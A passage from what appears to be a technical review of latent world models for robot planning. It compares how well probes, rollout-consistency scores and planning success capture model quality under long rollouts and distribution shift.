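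Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the planner's score, which is the distance between the predicted latent state and the goal's latent state. Suppose a latent state holds a puck's east-west position in metres and its north-south position in metres multiplied by ten. A probe can recover both exactly. But a plan that ends 20 centimetres north of the goal is 2 units away in latent space, and one that ends 1.5 metres west is only 1.5 units away, so the planner would choose the second plan even though it ends much farther from the goal.

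They also give a condition under which the ranking is safe. Suppose the encoder stretches real distances by a factor between μ and L, and the final latent state of a rollout is off by at most ε. If plans i and j really end at distances cᵢ and cⱼ from the goal, the planner is sure to prefer i when

μ · cⱼ > L · cᵢ + 2ε.

With μ = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.1, a plan that ends 10 centimetres from the goal is sure to score better than any plan that ends more than 40 centimetres away. The ratio of L to μ can't be worked out from a probe's R². The Gaussian regulariser doesn't control the ratio either, because it constrains only the overall distribution of latent states.

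DA-LeWM adds two small networks during training and discards them afterwards. The first infers the action from two successive latent states, and the second predicts the next action in a demonstration from the current latent state and the goal's latent state. To test whether these networks help the planner score plans, Wang and colleagues ranked 64 random plans by latent distance and by their true results in the simulator. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.28 for LeWorldModel and 0.42 with only the first network added. Adding that network alone also raised the success rate to 64%.

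Adding the second network raised success from 64% to 93%, but the rank correlation stayed about the same, at 0.41. Better ranking of random plans therefore can't explain this gain, which is the larger part of the improvement. By the last round of the planner's search, the correlation was close to zero for every model, so ranking in that round doesn't explain the difference either.

Much of the gap also seems to come from differences in learning speed. After ten passes through the data, DA-LeWM reached 98.7%, compared with the 96% that Maes and colleagues reported for LeWorldModel. Wang and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so some of the original gap may be due to chance. Probes did detect the complete failure that occurred without the regulariser, when the R² for the state was −6.14 and success was 2%.

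Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found that probes did not reveal that a model was broken. Singh rebuilt LeWorldModel from its published description and trained it on TwoRoom, where an agent moves between two rooms through a door. A linear probe recovered the agent's position with an R² of 0.998, but the prediction loss stopped improving within the first pass through the data.

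The main cause was a mistake in Singh's version of the data pipeline. The model had to predict movement over five steps but received only one of the five actions, so the action it received typically implied a movement that was off by about twice the real distance. The correct handling was in the published code but not in the published configuration files. After Singh fixed this and three related details, the loss on held-out data was 36 times lower, while the probe's R² was 0.997. The probe did not reveal the mistake because it measured the encoder, not the predictor's input.

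Prediction error is a more direct test than a probe score, but it did not reliably identify the best planner either. Singh compared three models, giving each 50 steps to reach goals taken from 25 or 100 frames later in a recording. One-step error is measured relative to the error from assuming that nothing moves.

| Model | One-step error | Success, 25 frames | Success, 100 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
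| Singh's, before the fixes | 0.83 | 78% | 54% |
| Released by Maes and colleagues | 0.41 | 84% | 12% |
| Singh's, after the fixes | 0.12 | 94% | 20% |

For nearby goals, the models that predicted more accurately succeeded more often. For distant goals, the least accurate model planned best, and the other two ended further from the goal on average than an agent taking random actions. Singh suspects that accurate models lead the planner to choose very large actions and overshoot. But the least accurate model also received one past frame instead of three, and Singh trained each model only once, so the cause is still uncertain.

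### Training models to be readable

Some researchers design training to make quantities readable. Their methods differ in how much information about the physical state they require, and in whether they improve prediction or planning.

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, assume the most. They train an encoder to output quantities such as position and angle, and replace the learned latent dynamics with equations of motion whose form they know. Training only has to find the unknown constants, such as a mass or a friction coefficient. For the puck, an engineer would supply the two equations for sliding and let training find γ. Any quantity in the equations is both readable and used, because the equations take the readable values as inputs.

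The encoder needs only rough labels, such as a range that contains the true position. Mao and colleagues generated these ranges from the true state, moving the centre of each range up or down at random. These random errors average out over a large dataset. A real sensor with a constant offset would be harder to learn from, because the encoder would learn the offset too.

The experiments used a cart-pole, a lunar lander and a small self-driving racing car. Over 30 steps, the method predicted the physical state more accurately than networks trained without physics. It also closely recovered the physical constants in the two tasks where their true values were known. A controller trained beforehand chose the actions, so the experiments tested prediction, not planning. The method fits one set of constants to the whole dataset, so it would need an extra component for PokeWorld, where mass and drag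 change from one episode to the next.

*Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds two training objectives to LeWorldModel and calls the result PSG-JEPA. The objectives use the joint angles, gripper state and hand pose that robots usually record anyway, and require no equations. One trains the model to predict the robot's state from a single latent state, and the other trains it to predict how the joint angles change between two latent states up to three frames apart. On a simulated task where an arm moves a cube, the correlation between a probe's reading of the hand's rotation and the true rotation was 0.98 for PSG-JEPA and at most 0.11 for LeWorldModel.

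That improvement is unsurprising because the hand's rotation was a training label, but planning improved too. Yan and colleagues trained a separate network to choose actions from the current and goal latent states. After five passes through the data, it succeeded in 95.0% of trials with PSG-JEPA and 80.7% with LeWorldModel. This network doesn't use the world model's predictions, so the result shows that PSG-JEPA's latent states are easier to learn control from, but it doesn't show that its rollouts are better. On a real two-armed robot, controllers succeeded in 79% of trials with PSG-JEPA's encoder and 60% with LeWorldModel's, averaged over three tasks.

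In a separate test of rollouts on the cube task, PSG-JEPA's squared error in latent space was 67% lower after 30 steps. But each model's error is measured in its own latent space. If more of PSG-JEPA's latent state represents the arm, which follows the actions closely, its error could be lower even if it predicts the cube no better.

Yan and colleagues also trained models with only one of the two objectives, which separates readability from planning more clearly.

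| Training labels | Robot state: probe correlation | Change of state: probe correlation | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LeWorldModel) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 80.7% |
| Robot state only | 0.93 | 0.72 | 81.3% |
| Joint-angle changes only | 0.69 | 0.67 | 93.3% |
| Both (PSG-JEPA) | 0.94 | 0.75 | 95.0% |

Labels for the robot's state made that state readable but hardly affected planning, whereas labels for joint-angle changes affected planning but did not make the state readable. Both probes, even the one for joint-angle changes, rank the two middle models in the wrong order, so an engineer who used either score to choose between them would pick the worse planner.

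*LpWM* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to learn sparse latent states, in which many of the numbers are exactly zero, without state labels or known physics. The motivation is an extreme case in which all possible states are divided into N small cells and each cell has its own latent coordinate, which is 1 if the state is in that cell and 0 otherwise. An action then moves the 1 from one coordinate to another. A matrix can do this, so the latent dynamics are linear even if the real dynamics are not. But for a state with d variables, the error shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d). For a puck with two position and two velocity variables, halving the error takes 16 times as many coordinates. *LpWM* therefore uses less sparse latent states, in which roughly a third to two thirds of the coordinates are nonzero.

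On PushT, sparse latent states raised planning success by up to 57 percentage points over LeWorldModel's when both models used a simple network to predict the next latent state. With the large transformer that LeWorldModel normally uses, sparse states had no clear advantage. Sparsity therefore seems to make the dynamics easier to learn, which matters less when the predictor is powerful.

Which coordinates are active can also be informative. Kuang and colleagues built a navigation task in which different zones push the agent in different directions. The set of active coordinates changed sharply at the borders between zones, even when the zones looked identical, so the model must have learned the borders from how the agent moved. The sizes of the active coordinates carried more information about the agent's exact position than the set did.

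This did not carry over directly to the cube task. The active set mostly changed with the arm's movement (correlation 0.87), not when the gripper touched the cube (0.05), which is when an inspector would want it to change. Kuang and colleagues then added a loss that penalises changes in the active set between neighbouring frames. The correlation with contact rose to 0.61, but planning success did not change.

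## Long rollouts compared with a simulator's true state

A planner relies on whole rollouts, while a probe reads only one latent state at a time. To test rollouts, researchers can run a learned model and a simulator with the same actions and measure how far the model's predictions diverge from the simulator's true state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did this with DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel.

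The researchers chose three simple tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems. In Pendulum, a motor must swing a pole upright and hold it there. In CartPole, a cart must do the same by moving along a rail. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must touch a target. Three to six numbers describe each system completely, so a model that fails on these tasks would probably fail on harder ones too. For each task, the researchers trained every model four times on camera images and four times on the true state, which includes velocities. LeWorldModel normally accepts only images, so they built a version that takes states.

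They then recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps per task under random actions. Each model produced one rollout from the start of each episode, using the recorded actions. They used latent rollout consistency (LRC) to test whether the rollouts follow the true dynamics, and probes to test whether different physical states get different latent states. A good probe score is evidence that different physical states do get different latent states, but not proof.

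### States and images

The table gives the results for CartPole. Velocity error is the probe's error as a percentage of the error under shuffled labels.

| Model | LRC from states, 10 steps | LRC from states, 30 steps | LRC from images, 10 steps | Velocity error, states | Velocity error, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 81.9% | 63.8% | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 83.4% | 29.6% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
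| LeWorldModel | 100.0% | 99.9% | 96.7% | 0.7% | 10.2% |

Across the three tasks, rollouts from image-trained models deteriorated faster than those from state-trained models and came close to the accuracy of predicting that nothing moves. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, reports LRC one second ahead for image-trained models, averaged over the same tasks. DreamerV3 scored 52%, TD-MPC2 16% and LeWorldModel 0%.

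The encoders encoded positions well, with probe errors between 0% and 7% in most conditions and little difference between states and images. Velocity errors were between 3% and 22%, and were much higher from images than from states. Rollout errors on CartPole were largest where the cart or pole moved fast.

LRC compares each model with its own encoder, so the scores might not be comparable across models. To check, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used their probes to decode the rollouts into physical units and compared them with the simulator's state. The two measures had a correlation of 0.81 and ranked the models in the same order. The researchers also repeated the test on episodes in which each model's own controller chose the actions. LRC was equal or lower in every case except LeWorldModel trained on images of Reacher, so unfamiliar test data probably don't explain the low scores. But a trained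 controller visits a narrower range of states, which weakens this check because R² falls when the states vary less, even if the errors stay the same size.

LRC measures the encoder and the latent dynamics together, so a low score does not always mean that the dynamics are wrong. In one experiment, the researchers planned with CartPole's exact dynamics but added noise to the encoder. LRC collapsed because the rollout amplified the error in the starting state, yet the reward could stay high and probes still worked.

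### Velocity and nonlinear views

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained new CartPole models that received the true velocities alongside the images, to find out how much of the gap between states and images comes from velocity. During a rollout, the models had to predict the velocities themselves. With three frames as input, adding velocities raised LRC at 10 steps from 30% to 81% for TD-MPC2 and from 97% to nearly 100% for LeWorldModel. With a single frame, LRC rose from 28% to 80% for TD-MPC2 and from 79% to 99% for LeWorldModel.

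The extra input probably helped by training the models to carry velocity forward in their latent states. A better estimate of the starting velocity can't have mattered much, because the test episodes began almost at rest. The extra input also made the encodings that LRC uses as its reference more accurate, which would raise the score by itself.

For DreamerV3, LRC fell from 64% to 38%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the velocity reached the part of the network that processes observations but not the part that predicts without them. TD-MPC2 also remained poor over longer rollouts. Given one frame and the true velocity, it scored 5% at 30 steps, while LeWorldModel scored 94%.

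An image is also a complicated nonlinear function of the physical state. To isolate this difficulty, the researchers gave the models CartPole's full state after scrambling its five numbers with an invertible network of one to three layers, so no information was lost. LeWorldModel still solved the task with one layer, which only mixes the numbers linearly. It failed with two layers, which include a nonlinear step, and both LRC and reward fell further with three. The probe's error for position was about 0.5% with one layer and just over 1.5% with two.

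The scrambling test is a cleaner experiment than the comparison between states and images because it changed only the coordinates. For CartPole, the LeWorldModel that takes states also has a different encoder and predictor, and its regulariser is a hundred times weaker, so images may not be responsible for the whole gap in the table.

### High reward from poor rollouts

Schmidt and colleagues measured a CartPole reward of 894 out of 1,000 for image-trained TD-MPC2, even though it is one of the worst predictors in the table. Image-trained LeWorldModel had an LRC of 97% at 10 steps, but its reward was only 151 in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's tests.

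TD-MPC2 can do this because its planner looks only three steps ahead. It scores a plan as

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V(z₃),

where the r's are predicted rewards, γ is a discount slightly below 1 and V is the value head's estimate of all later reward. Swinging a pole upright takes many more than three steps, and the pole may first have to move away from the goal. The value head has learned from experience which intermediate positions lead to reward, so the rollout needs to be right for only three steps. Then a new image arrives. DreamerV3's policy network likewise acts on a latent state that each new image corrects.

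Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested this explanation by discarding TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy heads and planning with its frozen latent dynamics alone. They trained a small network to read the physical state from the predicted latent states, then searched for actions that brought this state close to the goal. On Pendulum and CartPole, planning 10 or fewer steps ahead earned a reward close to that of random actions. The planner had to look 20 to 50 steps ahead to swing the pole up. At those horizons, the model trained on states earned about 900, as much as with its own controller, while the model trained on images levelled off at about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole.

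So the heads had been making up for weak long-range predictions in the image-trained model. But those predictions were still useful, since looking more than 10 steps ahead earned far more reward than stopping at 10. In Reacher, where the arm stays still unless a motor moves it, looking one step ahead was enough to earn about 950, so good control there is almost no evidence that long rollouts are accurate.

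The pattern also appeared in a much larger model, the released multi-task TD-MPC2, which has 317 million parameters and performs 30 tasks from state inputs. Across those tasks, the rank correlation between reward and LRC at 30 steps was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero. Most of the walking tasks had nearly the maximum reward but an LRC close to zero. LRC tended to be lower for systems with more state variables (rank correlation −0.53), so receiving the true state does not guarantee good rollouts either.

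Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. This conclusion fits the image-trained models much better than it fits two models trained on state. The LeWorldModel trained on CartPole's state is an apparent exception. It had an LRC of 99.9% at 30 steps and a velocity error under 1%, and it scored 757 by planning on its rollouts without a learned policy or value head. State-trained TD-MPC2 also scored about 900 using only its dynamics.

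The comparison also shows that rollouts may have to be very accurate. When LeWorldModel received one image and the true velocities, it had an LRC of 94.4% at 30 steps but earned only 195. That LRC leaves 5.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.1% for the state-trained version. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that a full swing-up takes longer than 30 steps, so even a good LRC at that horizon may not be enough.

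### Out of step, or shrunken

LRC combines two kinds of error that would affect a planner differently. The mean squared error of any prediction splits into three parts:

(m̂ − m)² + (ŝ − s)² + 2ŝs(1 − ρ),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the true values, m̂ and ŝ those of the predictions, and ρ the correlation between the two. The first part is a constant offset. The second appears when predictions vary too little or too much, and the third when they lose track of the truth.

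Suppose a weight on a spring moves 10 centimetres either side of its resting point. One model predicts the timing correctly but predicts that the weight moves only 5 centimetres either side. Another predicts the full movement but 8% of a cycle late. Both have a mean squared error of 12.5 square centimetres and an R² of 0.75. The first would make a planner underestimate the differences between plans, while the second could make it prefer the wrong plan.

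The two errors are also connected, because for a given correlation ρ, the squared error is smallest when ŝ = ρs. A model that has partly lost track of the true state therefore scores better if it shrinks its predictions toward the average. When ρ = 0, always predicting the average gives an R² of 0, whereas predictions that vary as much as the true state give −1.

In *LeHami*, Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) looked for shrinking latent states in models of five simulated systems: two pendulums, a weight on a spring, two orbiting bodies and a cart with a pole. They kept the encoder and the latent state fixed and compared predictors, each trained on rollouts of 8 steps. A predictor that shrinks the latent states by 1% a step reduces them to 92% of their size after 8 steps, which may barely affect the training loss, and to about 60% after 50.

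Four ratios compare the rollouts with encodings of the true future. One uses the distance between rollouts that began from different frames, and another uses the area of a small patch of neighbouring states. A ratio below 1 means that the rollout contracts. Rollouts from a simple network and a transformer contracted on all five systems by all four measures. After 50 steps on the spring, for example, the simple network kept 73% of the correct distance between rollouts and 17% of the correct area.

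On the spring, shrinkage accounted for 79% and 83% of the two predictors' squared position error. On the other systems, most of the error came from rollouts that stopped following the true state. LeWorldModel in its usual form, with its own latent state, had this problem without shrinking. Checking only whether rollouts still vary as much as real trajectories would therefore miss much of the failure.

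### Training on the model's own rollouts

Schmidt and colleagues attacked the problem by training on rollouts of 10, 20 or 40 steps. Starting from one encoded state, their model, world2vec, predicts a chain of latent states, and the loss adds up the squared distance to the encoding of what really happened at each step. If ẑⱼ is the prediction j steps ahead and zⱼ the encoding, the prediction part of the loss is

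w₁‖ẑ₁ − z₁‖² + w₂‖ẑ₂ − z₂‖² + … + w_K‖ẑ_K − z_K‖²,

where the w's weight the steps. A small error that grows along the chain now costs more than one that fades, and the dynamics get practice on the slightly wrong states that their own predictions produce.

The model also predicts the latent state's rate of change instead of the next latent state, and computes z' = z + Δt · f(z, a). Consecutive frames differ little, and with this formula the network no longer has to learn to copy what stays the same.

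Averaged over Pendulum, CartPole and Reacher, the two changes together raised LRC one second ahead to 96–98%, from 37–51% for similar models trained on single steps. At 30 steps, LRC rose from 0% to 73–86%. The model has about 300,000 parameters, while the LeWorldModel it was compared with has 18 million.

A model whose latent states had collapsed could still score well on LRC, so Schmidt and colleagues added a retrieval test. The test measured how often the predicted latent state was closer to the correct future than to any of 512 wrong ones. The better version of world2vec succeeded 71% of the time, DreamerV3 53%, TD-MPC2 12% and LeWorldModel 2%.

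Control improved less evenly. Trained without any reward signal, the better version scored 826 on Pendulum and 895 on Reacher, compared with 5 and 69 for LeWorldModel. It scored only 232 on CartPole, far below the reward-trained models. Schmidt and colleagues also trained encoders several times and checked whether the results matched after a linear change of coordinates and a shift. The match was 99.5% for LeWorldModel, even though its LRC one second ahead was zero, so a model can evidently learn the same coordinates every time without learning how they evolve.

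Training on rollouts in latent space does not update the decoder. The decoder is normally trained only on latent states that come from real observations or lie one step away from them, but in use it has to decode states that have drifted much further. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) describes a training method that decodes every state of the rollout and penalises the difference from the true observation. This improves the decoder and also sends a corrective signal back through the dynamics and the encoder.

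They tested the idea on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos, using 64 numbers to describe its state. With the extra loss, a rollout's error took 70 steps to reach half the system's normal variation, up from 39 for a baseline with the same number of parameters. The baseline already trained its latent states on rollouts, so this gain was in addition to any from rollout training. Chaos wasn't the main limit on rollout length, because at the system's average rate of divergence a small error grows by only about 35% in 70 steps.

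Part of the improvement came from the decoder. When both models' rollouts had drifted equally far from the correct latent state, the model trained with the extra loss decoded its rollouts more accurately, with an error of 0.28 against 0.38 at one typical distance. A probe trained only on encoded observations may likewise misread a drifted rollout, even if the rollout still contains the information. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider note the same risk in their check in physical units.

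To remedy this, Song, Wang and Li had TD-MPC2 predict several steps at once. This removes the feedback within each chunk of steps, but not between the chunks that make up a long rollout.

### Does latent space slow the errors?

*SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) appears to provide contrary evidence, because errors grew more slowly in its latent model than in one that predicted the physical state directly. The study modelled a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone, from simulated flights in which mass, drag and other properties varied. The latent model encodes the last half-second of states and actions and has only about 9,000 parameters.

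Rao and colleagues divided the error of a free-running rollout by the error of the same model when it received the true past at every step. A ratio of 1 means that feeding the model its own predictions adds no error. After 60 steps, the ratio was about 1.4 for the latent model and 2.4 for the direct one. A less accurate model can have a lower ratio, since errors of 3 metres with the true past and 4.2 metres without it give 1.4, while errors of 1 metre and 2.4 metres give 2.4. In this case the latent model also did better in absolute terms, adding about half as much new error per step as the direct model by the end.

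The result is compatible with Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's because SkyJEPA receives the drone's estimated position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate, so it doesn't have to extract motion from images. The state-trained models in the CartPole test also did well, and LeWorldModel did so over 30 steps. Neither result is evidence that a latent model would predict a drone's flight as well from camera images.

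The experiment also doesn't show that the latent space itself helps. The latent model was trained on 20-step rollouts, while Rao and colleagues describe the direct model as trained on single steps. In a fairer comparison, Shah and Shrestha trained a model without latent states on its own rollouts, and its predictions lasted 70 steps, the same as their best latent model's. Their system was fully observed, as the drone was, so training on rollouts seems to explain much of SkyJEPA's advantage better than predicting in latent space does.

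### Physics in the predictions

The largest improvement in the drone experiments came from known physics. Rao and colleagues first used an ordinary network to translate latent rollouts into physical states. The average position error was 5.56 metres, against 8.80 for the direct model, and the drone's predicted attitude was wrong by 40 degrees. They then had the network predict only corrections to the drone's acceleration,

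acceleration = (thrust / mass) · rotor direction − gravity + correction,

along with its angular acceleration, and computed velocity, position and attitude by adding up the changes step by step. This cut the errors to 1.43 metres and 4.7 degrees. A latent model that had learned by reconstructing states did almost as well with the same equations, at 1.53 metres and 5.3 degrees.

The equations start from the drone's known position and velocity, which may account for much of the gain. They also feed each predicted physical state into the next step, the process that Rao and colleagues blame for compounding error. That process can still be quite accurate with the right structure. In outdoor flights with a controller that planned 15 steps ahead and kept replanning, the drone strayed an average of 0.24 metres from a circular course, compared with 0.39 metres when it used the direct model. The model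 had trained only in simulation.

Yalovetzky and colleagues built a more general property into their model, LeHami, whose steps preserve volume in the latent space. Distinct rollouts therefore can't all shrink towards the same state, whatever the network has learned. LeHami divides the latent state into a position-like part q and a momentum-like part p, which it computes from the change in q over four frames. Each step changes p by an amount that depends only on q and the action, then q by an amount that depends only on p, then p again. Each of these changes can alter the shape of a group of states but not its volume, like sliding the cards in a deck sideways.

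After 30 steps on a pendulum without a motor, LeHami's angle error was 0.46 radians. The simple network and the transformer had errors of 1.15 and 1.07, close to the 1.20 from always predicting the average. When a version of LeHami updated q and p together, its rollouts expanded and it did no better than chance.

Preserving volume does not keep a rollout close to the simulator's true state. For the two orbiting bodies, LeHami's position error was more than twice that of either unconstrained predictor. On the pendulum with a motor, both unconstrained predictors were more accurate at 10 steps, but LeHami was more accurate by 30. LeWorldModel with three frames of input was more accurate than LeHami on four of the five systems and also reached more goals when planning.

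Friction is a harder obstacle. Drag slows the sliding puck to 95.1% of its velocity each frame, so a small patch of possible positions and velocities should shrink to about 8% of its area after 50 steps. LeHami's dynamics would keep that area constant, so the model couldn't learn the drag.

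## Planning and prediction under distribution shift

The rollout tests so far used the same scenery and physics as training. In a simulator, researchers can also change one and keep the other to find out which of them a model's success depends on.

### Recoloured scenes

In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) built a platform that changes the colour, size, shape or physics of a scene at the start of an episode and keeps the change until the end. They tested three latent world models, LeWorldModel, PLDM and DINO-WM, which had all learned PushT from the same expert recordings. The planner received a goal picture from 25 steps later in a recording and had 50 steps to match it. It carried out each 25-step plan in full before replanning, so it had little chance to correct mistakes.

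When the starts and goals came from expert recordings, the three models succeeded in 94%, 78% and 92% of episodes. When they came from recordings of random actions, success fell to 51%, 51% and 20%, although the scene looked the same. Unfamiliar situations therefore reduced success sharply even without any change in colour. The visual tests used the random recordings, so their baseline is the first row of this table.

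| Change to the scene | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of the agent | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the green T | 14% | 10% | 20% |
| Position of the green T | 32% | 18% | 4% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |

None of these changes affects how the block moves. Even the green T is only a visual reference marked on the table. The results for changed scenes are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 episodes per change. With so few episodes, a ten-point difference between two changes could be chance, but a fall from 51% to 6% could not. DINO-WM was already doing so badly that its results are weak evidence about the effect of colour.

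Success also fell for most changes in size and shape, but those tests change the physics as well as the appearance, because a larger block or a differently shaped agent makes contact differently.

LeWorldModel still planned well when the background was green or close to the original white, but it failed on most reds, blues and purples. Maes and colleagues suggest that the model relies on particular colour contrasts, and that green works better because the mark on the table is green. The models also still worked with a few distracting squares in the image, but success fell quickly as more appeared.

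In LeWorldModel and PLDM, prediction error rose as the test recordings moved further from the training data. But at each of four levels of shift, with 256 episodes per level, the errors of successful and failed plans overlapped heavily, so an engineer could not have used the error to tell which plans failed. Maes and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs, rather than larger prediction errors, cause the failures.

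The overlap doesn't quite establish this, because an error summed over the whole latent vector can hide the part that affects which plan is chosen. A new background might shift the latent states in a direction that no action affects. This could raise the prediction error but add the same amount to every plan's score, so the planner would still choose the same plan. A much smaller error in the block's position could make it choose a plan that misses.

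Unfamiliar actions also hurt performance. TD-MPC2 normally learns from its own attempts, but when trained only on the expert recordings, it solved 12% of PushT episodes. Maes and colleagues suspect that its controller chooses actions the experts never took. In a two-dimensional projection of the latent states, the controller's trajectories soon leave the region the recordings cover, which is consistent with this explanation. On other tasks, where the same code could collect its own experience, it matched or beat a standard reinforcement-learning method.

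### Encoder or latent dynamics?

A failed episode does not show which network failed. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence, because its method retrains chosen layers of a world model while the agent is using it. The agent carries out the first part of its plan and encodes what it then sees. The difference between this latent state and the predicted one is the training loss. The method then takes one gradient step on the five most recent transitions, and the agent replans. The model returns to its original weights at the start of the next episode.

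In one test, the model had learned to push blocks of four shapes and was then given three new ones. Adjusting only the predictor, the network that computes the latent dynamics, helped about as much as adjusting the encoder too. With blurred, noisy, dark or recoloured images, adjusting only the predictor helped less. This suggests that new shapes mainly cause errors in the latent dynamics, while visual changes cause errors in the encoder. The evidence is not conclusive, because a predictor can learn to compensate for a distorted latent state, which hides the encoder's fault.

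The gains were small when the block or the mark on the table turned red. Wang and colleagues think the model tells the block from the mark by colour. If so, this kind of retraining has a basic weakness, because the encoder also supplies the predictor's training target. If the encoder confuses the block with the mark, the predictor will learn from a target that misrepresents what happened.

New maze layouts are hard for both the encoder and the predictor, because a new wall changes the camera image and where a push leads. A model trained on 25 mazes reached the goal in 53% of episodes in five new ones. Adjusting the last layers of the encoder and the predictor raised this to 66%, and adjusting the predictor's first layer instead of its last raised it to 79%.

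Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, separate the networks in another way. They paired four frozen video encoders with the same planner and the same small predictor design, training a separate predictor for each encoder on two simulated robot tasks (opening a drawer and closing a door). They then degraded the images with heavy noise, snow or missing patches. V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 59 of 60 episodes on clean images and 83 of 180 on degraded ones, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 58 of 60 and 40 of 180. On degraded images, VideoPrism, which learned partly by matching videos to text, succeeded in 12 of 180 episodes, and VideoMAEv2 in 1. The V-JEPA encoders clearly coped better, but even V-JEPA 2.1's success rate fell by more than half.

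The stability of an encoder's features under distribution shift is a poor guide to how useful they remain. When half of the patches in a video were missing, VideoPrism's features stayed almost the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.98 to the originals, but a classifier using them recognised only 2.7% of actions. V-JEPA 2.1's features changed more, yet a classifier using them still recognised 46.1%.

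### Physics that changes out of sight

Changes in dynamics are a cleaner test of the latent dynamics, because the images can stay the same. In one test, Wang and colleagues cut the agent's mass in PointMaze to a fifth or made its damping twenty times stronger. Even without retraining, the success rate fell by at most 8 points, from 83–84% to 76–82% depending on the planner and the change.

One proposed explanation is that the model infers the new physics from the three recent frames it receives. Frequent replanning could produce the same result by correcting for a model that is wrong about mass. The success rate alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

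Pinon, Orsini and colleagues (2026), in *LeMémoire*, tested a much wider set of changes. Their ShiftedWorlds suite has 82 test conditions across PushT, Reacher and OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. They trained models on thousands of simulated worlds with different physics and sorted the test conditions by their relation to that training:

- 19 conditions stay within the training ranges.
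- 30 go beyond them, such as a friction of 2.0 when training stopped at 0.75.
- 16 change something that training never varied in that way, such as tilting the table.
- 17 combine two changes.

Only six of the 82 degrade or darken the image, and the encoder stays frozen, so most of the failures must come from the latent dynamics.

Training on many worlds doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the training data contains two kinds of table that look identical, in equal numbers, one with a drag of 0.5 per second and the other with 1.0. A puck launched at 1 metre per second glides 2 metres on the first kind and 1 metre on the second. Before the puck moves, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 1.5 metres, which is half a metre off on every table.

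The table shows planning success on PushT for models built on LeWorldModel.

| Model | Within range | Beyond range | New kind of change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel as released | 64.9% | 54.3% | 76.5% | 32.7% |
| Trained further on many worlds | 56.3% | 50.3% | 66.5% | 32.0% |
| The same, with AdaJEPA | 55.0% | 48.8% | 65.0% | 30.0% |
| The same worlds, with a memory | 86.3% | 72.3% | 84.5% | 53.2% |

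The released model was trained only on the standard world, where it succeeds 87.3% of the time in this test. Further training on many worlds made it worse in every column, as expected from the averaging argument.

The third column also shows that a new kind of change is not necessarily hard. On PushT, the new changes are tilted tables and a larger pusher. These probably disturb a plan less than rotating the commands by 30 degrees, which counts as within range. On Reacher, the new changes include swapped and reversed motor commands, and the released model succeeded only 14.9% of the time.

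### Remembering instead of retraining

The memory in the last row stores every transition the agent has carried out in its current world. Each entry holds the recent latent states and actions, the latent state that followed, and the original model's error in predicting it. A small network condenses these entries into a short code for the world's physics, and the predictor receives this code as an extra input. The weights never change. The memory starts empty in each world and persists across that world's 150 episodes.

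Most of the improvement came from the first episode stored in memory. In four worlds with altered commands or a stronger pusher, the prediction of where a push would end was off by 31 pixels with an empty memory, 12 after one episode and 10 after all 150.

Pinon and colleagues also tested whether the predictor uses the code. They kept the starting state, commands and weights fixed, and replaced the code for the standard world with the code for the world being tested. In three worlds, this more than halved the error in the predicted end of a push. Random codes of the same size gave larger errors. Because only the code changed, this is good evidence that the earlier error lay in the latent dynamics. The code still has gaps, since a linear probe could recover damping from it (R² = 0.84) but not friction (R² = −0.43).

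Memory can also lower the success rate. When the agent received a memory from a different world, success under two changes fell to 19.8%, below the 32.0% of the model without memory. When the world switched every 25 episodes, the agent succeeded 56.8% of the time if it kept its whole memory and 66.3% if it kept only the last 50 transitions.

Across three environments and two base models, the memory outperformed AdaJEPA in all 12 comparisons beyond the training range or under two changes, significantly in 11. These results are still consistent with AdaJEPA's published gains, because success rose from 50.7% to 80.7% when Pinon and colleagues ran its released code in its original setting.

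Part of the difference may come from the number of updates. In the LeWorldModel tests, the agent planned only twice per episode, so AdaJEPA could update only once before the second plan. Its original setting allowed 20 or more plans. But more updates did not always help. On Reacher, with a different base model that replanned up to ten times per episode, AdaJEPA raised success within the training range from 70.8% to 79.1% but left it at about 23% beyond that range, where the memory model reached 62.3%. AdaJEPA resets its weights between episodes, and keeping the altered weights instead made it 21 to 59 points worse on PushT.

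The memory's advantage also varies. On PushT with this second base model, the memory model and the released model, which was trained on only one world, both succeeded 51.8% of the time under two changes. In the other three groups, the memory model led by less than 4 points. The agent replanned after every action here, which may have compensated for wrong predictions, but the planner and its inputs also differed. On OGBench-Cube with LeWorldModel, the memory model scored 61.4% on new kinds of change, while the version without memory scored 66.4%.

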